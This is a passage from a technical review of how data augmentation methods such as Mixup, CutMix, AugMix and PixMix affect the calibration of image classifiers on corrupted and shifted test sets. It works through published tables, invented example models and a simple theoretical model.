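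*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides a more controlled example, using models for geospatial images with increasing cloud cover. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the signed calibration error under heavy cloud but raised the ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. Accuracy under heavy cloud barely changed, so lower confidence must have produced most of the improvement there.

### Lower confidence or higher accuracy

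A method can also shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images by classifying more of them correctly. Label-preserving augmentation should raise accuracy this way because it trains the network on distorted images, while label mixing should lower confidence because it trains the network on labels split between classes.

Higher accuracy shrinks the gap only if confidence rises by less. This probably happens on corrupted images because augmentation makes them less unusual to the network. Suppose a third invented model, the robust model, has the same accuracy and confidence at each severity as the baseline has two severities lower. At severity 5, it then matches the baseline at severity 3. Its confidence is 10 points higher than the baseline's at severity 5 and its accuracy is 21 points higher, so its gap is 13 points instead of 24.

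Wen and colleagues found both effects on CIFAR-100 using BatchEnsemble, which averages the predictions of four networks that share most of their weights. Their variant of Mixup, CAMixup, applies Mixup only to classes where the model is overconfident on held-out images. The figures for corrupted images are averages over corruption types and severities.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
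|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 19.1% |
| Mixup | 83.1% | 9.7% | 59.3% | 8.8% |
| CAMixup | 83.0% | 2.3% | 59.7% | 8.9% |
| AugMix | 83.6% | 3.0% | 67.1% | 7.1% |

The table doesn't list mean confidence, but accuracy plus ECE gives an upper bound. Confidence should be close to that bound if a model is overconfident on nearly all the corrupted sets, as the standard model probably is. On corrupted images, mean confidence is therefore about 73% for standard training, at most 68% for Mixup and at most 74% for AugMix. Compared with standard training, Mixup raised accuracy by 5 points and lowered confidence by at least 5. AugMix raised accuracy by 13 points, with confidence at most a point higher. On clean images, Mixup lowered confidence by roughly 11 points, close to the 12 in the invented example.

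Mixup therefore does not improve calibration on corrupted images only by lowering confidence. Pinto and colleagues likewise found that Mixup raised a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.6% to 81.7%.

CAMixup avoids the harm to calibration on clean images and keeps nearly all the improvement on corrupted ones. This can fit the account, because restoring confidence everywhere should worsen calibration on severely corrupted images but improve it on mildly corrupted ones, where Mixup may still be underconfident. An average over severities can hide both changes.

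The two effects also add up, so once AugMix has removed most of the overconfidence, lowering confidence further can make the model underconfident. When Wen and colleagues added Mixup to AugMix in the same kind of ensemble, ECE on corrupted images fell from 7.1% to 4.8% on CIFAR-100 but rose slightly, from 2.6% to 2.8%, on CIFAR-10, where AugMix had left little error. On clean images, adding Mixup worsened calibration on both datasets.

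Overshooting might also explain some of the large calibration errors of Mixup variants on corrupted images. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the NoisyMix variant had an ECE of 20.8% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding a training term cut this to 7.8% and changed accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. ECE doesn't show whether NoisyMix was underconfident or overconfident, so this explanation is a guess. The same paper found that stronger mixing can substantially increase calibration error, so more mixing is not a safe way to improve calibration on corrupted images.

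AugMix can also worsen calibration on clean images. It raised the clean ECE of an ensemble of four independently trained CIFAR-100 networks from 2.1% to 5.1%. Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix should not reduce confidence, because it doesn't change the labels. However, its consistency loss may do so, because it pulls the prediction for the original image towards the less certain predictions for the altered copies.

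### What each explanation predicts about temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can separate the two effects. Suppose a method does nothing except divide every logit by a constant $s$, so that $z' = z/s$. If $T$ is the best temperature for the baseline on clean images, the best temperature for the method is $T/s$, and

$$\frac{z'}{T/s} = \frac{z}{T}.$$

After temperature scaling, the two networks give identical probabilities on every image, clean or corrupted, so a method that only lowers confidence would have no advantage. A gain in accuracy would remain, because temperature scaling never changes the predicted class.

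The difference can be seen in the invented models. For simplicity, the correction here shifts all of a model's confidences by the same number of points, chosen to make its clean gap zero.

| Signed gap after correction | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | +4 | +7 | +10 | +15 | +21 | 11.4 |
| Model with lower confidence | 0 | +4 | +7 | +10 | +15 | +21 | 11.4 |
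| Robust model | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +7 | +10 | 4.2 |

Before the correction, the lower-confidence model had the smallest average gap, 5.2 points against 7.2 for the robust model. After the correction, the lower-confidence model was no better than the baseline, and its gap on corrupted images had more than doubled. Hekler and colleagues saw such a reversal with EVA, whose ECE at severities 4 and 5 was higher after temperature scaling than before.

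A real temperature doesn't shift all confidences equally. With two classes, halving the logits lowers a confidence of 98% to 88%, one of 88% to 73%, and one of 60% to 55%. A method that lowers every confidence by 12 points is not quite equivalent to a temperature, so most but not all of its advantage should vanish.

### How split labels lower confidence

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) first reported that Mixup reduces overconfidence and found that blending the images without the labels does not.

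*On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposed mechanism on *On Mixup Regularization*, which rewrites Mixup as a fixed transformation plus random noise. When classes are equally common, the transformation of the labels is the same as label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to all the others. Wang and colleagues call the result a confidence penalty.

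They tested this by training networks on four partial versions of Mixup:

- the transformation without the noise, which softens the labels;
- split labels on unblended images;
- blends of two images from the same class, which keep one-hot labels;
- blends of any two images, labelled with the first image's class only.

The two versions with softened labels made the networks less confident during training, unlike the two with one-hot labels, so the labels account for the loss of confidence, as the mechanism requires. The gain in accuracy also depended on the split labels, as in the original Mixup experiments. On CIFAR-100, full Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average over four residual networks. Blending with only the first label raised it by 0.2 points, and same-class blending lowered it by 1.1.

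Wang and colleagues used only clean test sets, but the sets differ greatly in difficulty, which is a partial proxy for corruption. Their ResNet-50 results before recalibration fit the signed-gap account well.

| Test set | Accuracy without Mixup | ECE without Mixup | ECE, $\alpha = 0.1$ | ECE, $\alpha = 0.5$ | ECE, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 13.7% |
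| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 12.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 49.3% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 7.4% |

The ordinary network has little overconfidence to correct on the two easy sets, so $\alpha = 0.5$ already overcorrects there, but it gives the lowest error on the two hard sets. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) also found that confidence drops quickly as $\alpha$ grows, until the network is underconfident. A user who tunes $\alpha$ for calibration on clean CIFAR-10 would probably choose too small a value for heavily corrupted CIFAR-10, while tuning it on the corrupted images would make the network underconfident on the clean ones.

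The high entropy that Pinto and colleagues found on blended images also occurs on ordinary test images and on images from classes absent from the training data. Mixup therefore lowers confidence on easy images as well as difficult ones. This improves calibration on corrupted images that would otherwise get overconfident predictions, but worsens it on clean images that the network classifies correctly.

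### A mathematical model of the effect

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove when Mixup helps in a simplified setting. (The first author is Linjun Zhang, not the Hongyi Zhang who introduced Mixup.) There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An input $x$ has $p$ dimensions and equals $y\theta^*$ plus Gaussian noise, here with variance 1. The classifier estimates $\theta^*$ from $n$ examples by $\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ and gives class 1 the probability

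$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2v)}, \qquad v = \hat\theta^\top x.$$

Among inputs with the same $v$, the true share of class 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2rv)}, \qquad r = \frac{\hat\theta^\top\theta^*}{\|\hat\theta\|^2} \approx \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2 + p/n}.$$

Since $r$ is below 1, the classifier is overconfident, and multiplying its logits by $r$ would calibrate it. The overconfidence comes from estimation error. Small errors in $p$ coordinates make $\hat\theta$ longer without pointing it any closer to $\theta^*$, and a longer $\hat\theta$ gives larger logits. The overconfidence grows with $p/n$, the number of dimensions per example.

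In the same formula, Mixup multiplies $\hat\theta$ by the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, apart from a term that vanishes in large samples. When $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, this average is $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$, which is 2/3 at $\alpha = 1$ and never falls below 1/2. Mixup improves calibration if this factor brings the logits closer to their calibrated size.

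The theorems follow from comparing the factor with $r$. If $p/n$ is neither too small nor too large, some mixing strength improves calibration. If $p/n$ is close to zero, the classifier is already nearly calibrated, and any fixed amount of Mixup worsens its calibration. If the class means are far enough apart, the benefit of a little mixing grows with $p/n$.

Another theorem covers shifted test inputs, which have a different mean, $\theta'$, but the same noise. It holds if $(\theta' - \theta^*)^\top\theta^* \le p/(2n)$. This condition limits only shifts that move the class means further apart, although Zhang and colleagues summarize it as a shift that is not too large. It allows any shift that moves the means closer together, as a corruption that blurs the distinction between classes would. Again, the theorem shows only that some mixing strength helps.

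The formulas can reproduce the invented table's pattern. With $\|\theta^*\| = 2$ and $p/n = 0.2$, accuracy is about 97% and $r$ is 0.95. Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the logits by 0.67, which shrinks them too much and worsens calibration on clean inputs. If a shift moves the class means to a fraction $s$ of their original distance, the calibrated factor becomes $0.95s$. At $s = 0.7$, accuracy is about 91% and the calibrated factor is 0.67, so the Mixup classifier is perfectly calibrated. For stronger shifts it is overconfident, but always less so than the ordinary classifier. With ten times as many dimensions per example, $r$ would be 0.67 without any shift, and the same Mixup classifier would be calibrated on clean inputs.

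However, this model is much simpler than an image classifier. It has two classes, a linear boundary and a known noise level, and its classifier is computed by averaging examples rather than by minimizing cross-entropy. A trained network can offset some of the label softening by responding more steeply to blended images. Mixup had almost no effect in the small cross-entropy example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*.

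Zhang and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 1$, varying the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks and could raise it for small ones, as the theory suggests if capacity plays the role of dimension. But capacity alone does not predict the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ raised the ECE of all four of their residual networks on CIFAR-10, from 3.5% to 11.2% for the 152-layer network. Residual networks are usually far more accurate on CIFAR-10 than fully connected ones, so they probably had less overconfidence for Mixup to correct.

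### Is Mixup more than a temperature?

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, Mixup multiplies all logits by essentially the same number, which is equivalent to changing the temperature. Temperature scaling on clean data would then remove Mixup's whole effect under shift. The built-in temperature could still be useful where labelled examples are scarce and users seldom recalibrate, which is where Zhang and colleagues particularly recommend Mixup.

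Wang and colleagues argue that Mixup does more than this, and that the additional effect is harmful. They think the confidence penalty limits how much later correction can improve calibration. Their evidence is that Mixup networks usually had a higher ECE than ordinary ones after temperature scaling, which could not happen if the two networks differed only by a temperature.

Pinto and colleagues have indirect evidence that Mixup lowers confidence more on some images than on others. They measured how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could tell its test images from house numbers by the uncertainty of their predictions. The score, which is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, fell from 96.0% with ordinary training to 87.5% with Mixup. A temperature could not change this score if there were only two classes, because it would keep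 images in the same order of confidence, but with ten classes it can reorder some of them. The drop therefore suggests an uneven effect but doesn't prove one.

Training that lowers confidence more on some inputs than on others could also improve calibration. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) examines the last layer of Mixup networks and attributes their better calibration to a geometric arrangement in which confidence and accuracy fall together. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) considers classes that overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either. A network that fits its training labels is nearly certain everywhere, although it should be certain only outside the overlap. A single temperature can't correct this, because it lowers confidence in both regions. The paper proves that temperature scaling gets worse as the overlap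 grows and becomes no better than random with many classes, while a modified Mixup loss can still give reasonably good calibration. In its experiments, which created overlap by adding wrong labels to image datasets, Mixup clearly beat ordinary training.

Corruption can also make an image ambiguous, for example when fog hides the features that distinguish two dog breeds. But the theorem of Chidambaram and Ge assumes that the classes already overlap in the training data. It does not cover a network trained on clear photographs and tested on foggy ones.

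## How does calibration error change as corruption becomes more severe?

With ordinary training, calibration error rises as corruption becomes more severe, as Ovadia and colleagues found for every method they tested. It rises more slowly with AugMix and PixMix. With Mixup, the error on clean images is often much higher than with ordinary training, but it changes little or even falls when the images are corrupted.

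### Curves by severity

Hendrycks and colleagues plotted RMS calibration error against corruption severity for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with clean images as severity zero. They describe the error with AugMix, and also with ensembles, as "remarkably steady" even at high severity, although the networks make more mistakes as severity increases. For the error to stay steady, mean confidence must fall roughly as fast as accuracy.

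The PixMix paper has a similar plot for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. The plot compares only PixMix and the baseline. Calibration error rises with severity for both, but much more slowly for PixMix.

Neither paper plots calibration error against corruption severity for Mixup or CutMix, even though Mixup is the method most likely to have a V-shaped curve, with its lowest error at some middle severity. Wen and colleagues attribute the low ECE of Mixup ensembles on CIFAR-10-C to the overconfidence of models at high intensities, but their comparison averages ECE over all corruption types and intensities, so it doesn't show how ECE changes with severity.

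A method's average calibration error over the five severities still gives some information about how the error changes with severity. If the average is lower than the error on clean images, the error must have dropped below its clean value at one or more severities.

### Four networks on CIFAR-10

In the AugMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional networks (an All Convolutional Network, a DenseNet, a wide residual network and a ResNeXt) with each method. The table gives averages over the four networks, in per cent. The last column gives the lowest and highest calibration error among them.

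| Training | Error, clean | Error, CIFAR-10-C | RMS, clean | RMS, CIFAR-10-C | Range of RMS, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.4 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 16.4 to 27.6 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 9.7 to 12.9 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 15.4 to 25.6 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 10.4 to 15.0 |

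Mixup has by far the highest calibration error of the first four methods on clean images and the second lowest on corrupted ones. The clean error is almost certainly underconfidence, because a network that is right 94.8% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5.2 points on average, which makes an RMS error of 13.9 hard to reach that way.

All four Mixup networks had a lower calibration error on corrupted images than on clean ones, by 1.8 to 2.9 points. A V-shaped curve would produce this result. The paper's formula is for a single test set, so the CIFAR-10-C figure could be an average over the 75 corrupted sets or one calculation on all of them together. In a joint calculation, underconfidence on mildly corrupted images could cancel overconfidence on severely corrupted ones. But this cancellation would also require the signed gap to have risen from its negative value on clean images.

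AugMix has the lowest calibration error on corrupted images for every network, but on CIFAR-10 its error still more than doubles between clean and corrupted images. With 100 predictions per bin, removing the bias from small bins would lower AugMix's error only from 8.5 to about 7.8 and the baseline's from 23.0 to about 22.5.

CutMix's calibration error is 26% below the baseline's on clean images but only 15% below on corrupted ones, and its accuracy on corrupted images is slightly worse than the baseline's. With the ResNeXt, CutMix was less well calibrated than the baseline on both clean and corrupted images.

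CutMix and Mixup both split the label, but they may behave differently because CutMix is easier for a network to detect. A pasted rectangle has sharp edges, so a network can learn to lower its confidence only when it detects one. It would then remain overconfident on a foggy photograph, which has no such rectangle. A faint Mixup blend is harder to tell from an ordinary photograph, so the lower confidence would spread to clean and corrupted images alike. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

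For comparison, the table includes a row for adversarial training, which trains on images altered slightly to fool the network. It made the networks much less accurate on clean images and barely more accurate on corrupted ones, yet it halved the calibration error on corrupted images. Good calibration under corruption is therefore possible with very little gain in accuracy on corrupted images.

### ImageNet-C and a second set of corruptions

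In the PixMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and used AugMix without its consistency loss. Stylized ImageNet, included here for comparison, adds training photographs redrawn in other styles. All figures are percentages.

| Training | RMS, clean | RMS, ImageNet-C | RMS, ImageNet-C-bar | Error, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
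| Baseline | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 61.0 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 55.0 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 59.8 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 56.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 4.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 57.6 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 44.3 |

Mixup does much less damage on clean images here than it did on CIFAR-10. Its calibration error is within 0.2 points of the baseline's, and on ImageNet-C it is almost 5 points lower. This fits what a weaker blend (researchers usually choose a small $\alpha$ on ImageNet) and a harder dataset should do. (On ImageNet-R, in the same experiments, Mixup is much worse calibrated than the baseline.)

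AugMix now ranks behind Mixup on ImageNet-C, and its calibration error is twice what it is on clean images. These results are hard to reconcile with the steady curve in the AugMix paper. The missing consistency loss or the different training schedule could explain the difference.

PixMix is only slightly better calibrated than Stylized ImageNet on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar its calibration error is more than 7 points lower than that of every other method. Mintun and colleagues chose the ImageNet-C-bar corruptions to be different from those in ImageNet-C, not from PixMix's training pictures, so this result is weaker evidence than it may seem that PixMix generalizes to unfamiliar corruptions.

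PixMix's lower average error rate may come partly from training on images that resemble some of the test corruptions. PixMix lowered the error rate by 38 points on images overlaid with concentric sine waves, by 33 points for single-frequency waves and by 29 points for plasma noise. These three of the ten corruption types account for about three fifths of the average gain. PixMix mixes fractals into its training images, and plasma noise is a fractal-like texture. It also mixes in pictures that strongly activate the early layers of a network, and these pictures tend to consist of stripes and waves. Resemblance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the error rate also fell by 4 to 22 points on the other seven types. The paper does not report calibration errors for single corruption types, which would help to settle the matter.

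The appendix's breakdown of CutMix's errors on ImageNet-C is unreliable because its row is identical to the baseline's for all 15 corruption types. Someone probably copied the baseline's row by mistake, since the 15 values average 78.3, which is closer to the baseline's reported mean corruption error of 78.2 than to CutMix's 77.8. The calibration figures for CutMix don't have this problem, as they differ from the baseline's on every test set.

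### CIFAR-100, and combinations of methods

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a 40-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100. These are its RMS calibration errors, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.6 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| Mixup | 10.5 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| CutMix | 12.2 | 29.3 | 26.5 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 12.5 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
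| PixMix | 7.0 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| PixMix with CutMix | 4.4 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, Mixup improves calibration even on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the same network trained with Mixup had a higher calibration error than the baseline on clean images (12.5% against 6.4%) but a lower one on corrupted images (12.1% against 22.7%). A user who looked only at calibration on clean test images would therefore choose Mixup over ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and reject it on CIFAR-10, although it helps under corruption on both.

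On CIFAR, AugMix loses part of its calibration advantage when the corruptions are less familiar. Between CIFAR-100-C and CIFAR-100-C-bar, its calibration error rises by 3.7 points while the baseline's falls slightly. The same happens on CIFAR-10, where AugMix's error rises from 9.4% to 12.6%. Mintun and colleagues had shown that robustness methods lose accuracy on such corruptions, and calibration appears to suffer too. On ImageNet, however, AugMix's error was 23% below the baseline's on ImageNet-C and 28% below it on ImageNet-C-bar.

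On CIFAR-10-C, PixMix has a calibration error of 3.7% and an accuracy of 90.5%. That error is close to the limit of what these measurements can detect. If the bins held 100 predictions, as in the AugMix paper, a perfectly calibrated network with the same accuracy could still score as much as 2.9%.

Most of PixMix's calibration gain seems to come from the outside pictures. Mixing CIFAR-100 images only with altered copies of themselves gave a calibration error of 15.5% on corrupted images, almost double the 8.1% of full PixMix, though the error rate was only 3.6 points higher. Mixing only with outside pictures gave a calibration error of 6.0%, lower than full PixMix, with a slightly higher error rate.

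Calibration also depends on the kind of picture mixed in. Fractals alone gave a calibration error of 8.7% and an error rate of 32.3%. Feature visualizations alone gave a lower error rate (30.3%) but a slightly higher calibration error (9.9%). With 300,000 ordinary photographs from the web, the calibration error was 12.9%.

PixMix keeps one-hot labels, so it isn't obvious why it would reduce confidence. One possible explanation is that it obscures some training images so heavily that the network can't reliably identify the object. The network would then keep making mistakes during training, and the loss would penalize confident predictions.

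Adding CutMix to PixMix lowered the calibration error further on all three test sets. The error rate on CIFAR-100-C rose slightly, from 30.5% to 30.9%, so better accuracy can't explain the lower calibration error there. CutMix probably removed some of the overconfidence that PixMix had left.

Combining two label-mixing methods can make calibration much worse. When Huang and colleagues, who developed IPMix, added CutMix to Mixup on CIFAR-100, calibration error rose from 10.5% to 22.7% with almost no change in accuracy. These figures appear to be for clean images, because the baseline error of 14.6% matches the clean-image value in the PixMix paper. Each method lowers confidence, and together they probably lowered it far too much.

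### Fewer mistakes or lower confidence?

The published error rates allow a rough estimate of how each method improved calibration under corruption. If a network is overconfident on nearly all corrupted images, and if its RMS error is close to its signed gap, then

$$\text{change in mean confidence} \approx \text{drop in error rate} - \text{drop in RMS error}.$$

If a method lowers both the error rate and the calibration error by 10 points, confidence has stayed the same and higher accuracy has narrowed the gap between them. If the calibration error falls by 15 points while the error rate still falls by 10, confidence must have fallen by about 5.

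The table applies this to the PixMix paper's figures. Values are in percentage points relative to the baseline, and a negative drop means an increase.

| Test set and training | Drop in error rate | Drop in RMS error | Implied change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C: Mixup | 2.0 | 18.2 | −16.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C: CutMix | −1.5 | 1.9 | −3.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C: AugMix | 14.6 | 12.4 | +2.2 |
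| CIFAR-100-C: PixMix | 19.5 | 23.1 | −3.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C: Mixup | 5.4 | 10.6 | −5.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C: CutMix | −0.1 | 4.1 | −4.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C: AugMix | 14.0 | 13.3 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C: PixMix | 16.9 | 19.0 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet-C-bar: Mixup | 6.0 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| ImageNet-C-bar: CutMix | 1.2 | 5.4 | −4.2 |
| ImageNet-C-bar: AugMix | 4.5 | 5.7 | −1.2 |
| ImageNet-C-bar: PixMix | 16.7 | 14.9 | +1.8 |

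This calculation only roughly estimates confidence, because the RMS error is usually larger than the absolute signed gap. If the true gaps on CIFAR-100-C were all 85% of the RMS errors, the implied changes in mean confidence would be about −13.5 points for Mixup, +4.1 for AugMix and −0.1 for PixMix. Mixup's loss of confidence would still be large, but PixMix's small loss would nearly disappear. The safest reading is that PixMix left mean confidence on corrupted images roughly unchanged and made far more of the predictions correct.

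On CIFAR-100-C, fewer mistakes can explain at most 2 of Mixup's 18 points, and they are enough to explain all of AugMix's gain. ImageNet-C-bar is different, because there Mixup's gain in accuracy nearly matches its gain in calibration. A small $\alpha$ could explain this too. (ImageNet-C itself is unsuitable for the calculation, since the paper reports its errors only relative to those of AlexNet.)

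The estimated 5-point drop in Mixup's confidence on CIFAR-10-C is probably too small. Mixup was already underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, so underconfidence could also account for much of its 12.1% calibration error on corrupted ones. If the signed gap between its confidence and accuracy on corrupted images were near zero, its confidence would have fallen by about 17 points, similar to the drop on CIFAR-100-C.

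For CIFAR-10-C, the four-network averages in the AugMix paper are similar to the other paper's results, at about −6 points for Mixup, −5 for CutMix and +2 for AugMix. This agreement is reassuring because the two papers used mostly different networks and different versions of AugMix.

Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about unrelated pictures, is a good benchmark for how well lower confidence can reduce calibration error without higher accuracy. In the PixMix paper's appendix, its error rate on CIFAR-100-C is 50.3%, compared with 50.0% for the baseline, and its calibration error is 13.8%, compared with 31.2%. (The main table lists 51.5% and 15.2% for Outlier Exposure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Mixup's calibration error is about the same, at 13.0%.

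### Ensembles leave less to correct

If Mixup works mainly by lowering confidence, it should help less when something else has already lowered it. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks lowers confidence, because the average is less certain wherever the networks disagree. Wen and colleagues trained ensembles of four wide residual networks and report these ECE values, in per cent.

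| Training of the four networks | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| CAMixup | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| AugMix with Mixup | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

With independent networks, Mixup lowered the ECE by 4.9 points on CIFAR-100-C and 1.8 points on CIFAR-10-C. In BatchEnsemble, whose networks share weights, it lowered the ECE about twice as much, by 10.3 and 3.6 points respectively.

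The CAMixup row suggests that the Mixup ensemble was underconfident even on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. CAMixup applies Mixup only to classes where the model is overconfident, which restores confidence on the others. This should have increased the ensemble's calibration error if the remaining error was mostly overconfidence, but ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.4% with almost the same accuracy. Adding Mixup to AugMix worsened calibration on all four test sets, whereas adding it to BatchEnsemble had improved calibration on CIFAR-100-C.

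The choice of measure affects how large Mixup's benefit looks. For BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10-C, Mixup lowered the ECE from 12.9% to 9.3%, slightly below CAMixup's 9.7%. Wen and colleagues also computed the squared kernel calibration error, which needs no bins. Mixup lowered this error only from 0.026 to 0.024, while CAMixup lowered it to 0.019. They describe the rankings under the two measures as consistent, but these values reverse the order of Mixup and CAMixup.

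### IPMix and newer measurements

Huang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C comparison with a ResNet-50 trained for 180 epochs. The third column repeats the PixMix paper's values for comparison.

| Training | RMS, IPMix experiments | RMS, PixMix experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Mixup | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| CutMix | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| AugMix | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| PixMix | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| IPMix | 7.1 | not tested |

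The baseline results are identical, but the order of Mixup and AugMix is reversed. Huang and colleagues probably used AugMix with its consistency loss, which may explain AugMix's better result. Mixup's 2-point difference could come from a different value of $\alpha$ or from the longer training. The ranking of Mixup and AugMix on ImageNet-C depends on the training recipe, so it would be unwise to treat it as a property of the methods.

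IPMix's calibration error is only 0.1 points lower than PixMix's, while the two measurements of PixMix differ by 0.9 points. IPMix does make fewer mistakes, with a mean corruption error of 63.0% against 65.4%. Removing any of its three components raised its calibration error on ImageNet-C, to 7.8% without patches, 8.2% without mixing across the whole picture and 8.8% without ordinary image operations.

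Two of the accuracy figures in the same table look swapped. Huang and colleagues list a mean corruption error of 76.5% for Mixup and 73.1% for Cutout, while the PixMix paper lists 72.7% for Mixup and 76.9% for Cutout. The calibration errors do not look swapped, since the table's 11.3% for Cutout is close to the 11.1% in the PixMix paper.

In *InstructMixup*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) add fractals only to the most conspicuous parts of an image and keep the original label. They report better results than nine other augmentation methods on calibration and on corruption robustness, which they list as separate tests.

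A more direct re-measurement comes from Gong's (2026) bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, *A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods*. Gong trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10. The corrupted figures are averages over 19 corruption types, four more than usual, and all values are percentages.

| Training | ResNet-18: corrupted accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE | ViT-B: corrupted accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE |
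|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.3 | 7.4 | 16.3 | 89.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Mixup | 71.0 | 3.4 | 10.3 | 90.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| CutMix | 66.9 | 11.7 | 8.2 | 90.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| AugMix | 76.0 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 88.4 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

With the ResNet-18, all three methods again reduce calibration error on corrupted images, but the results for CutMix and Mixup are reversed. CutMix now has the highest calibration error on clean images and the lowest on corrupted ones, although it makes more mistakes than the baseline. Its ECE falls as corruption becomes more severe, which suggests that it is strongly underconfident on clean images. Mixup improves calibration on both clean and corrupted images.

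The settings explain part of this. Gong used $\alpha = 0.2$ for Mixup, a mild setting for CIFAR, and $\alpha = 1$ for CutMix, applied with a probability of one half. If that probability refers to the share of training images, the average label weight is about 0.91 for Mixup and 0.89 for CutMix. This small difference can't easily produce calibration errors of 3.4% and 11.7% on clean images. How the images are blended, or how well a given network can learn from them, must matter too.

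The ResNet-18 results also come from a weak network. Its baseline classified only 84.6% of clean images correctly, while the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained reached 95.6%. A network that hasn't learned ordinary images well may also recognize pasted patches poorly, and would then have low confidence on more images. This could explain why these results differ from CutMix's good clean calibration in the AugMix paper, but it is speculative.

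The ViT-B was almost certainly pretrained on other images, since it classified 97.8% of clean images correctly after only 30 epochs. CutMix gave it the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. AugMix improved the ResNet-18's accuracy the most of the three methods, but it made the ViT-B slightly less accurate under corruption and lowered its ECE by less than a point.

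## Do the gains carry over to renditions, sketches and other natural shifts?

In a natural shift, the test images come from another source, such as drawings or newly collected photographs, rather than being corrupted copies of the original ones. Some of the gains on corrupted images carry over to natural shifts, but the published results for Mixup conflict. On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues found that Mixup more than doubled the calibration error, while Pinto and colleagues found that it cut the error by more than a quarter.

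The ImageNet measurements compared here date from 2021 to 2023. They all use a ResNet-50 and none covers medical or satellite images, so they offer limited evidence about other shifts.

### Opposite results on ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions, including paintings, tattoos, origami, plush toys and video game graphics, according to Hugging Face's *ImageNet-R*. The table gives calibration errors in per cent, without temperature scaling. The first two columns are RMS errors and the third is adaptive ECE.

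| Training | PixMix experiments | IPMix experiments | RegMixup experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.48 |
| Mixup | 44.6 | 41.7 | 14.70 |
| CutMix | 43.5 | 44.2 | – |
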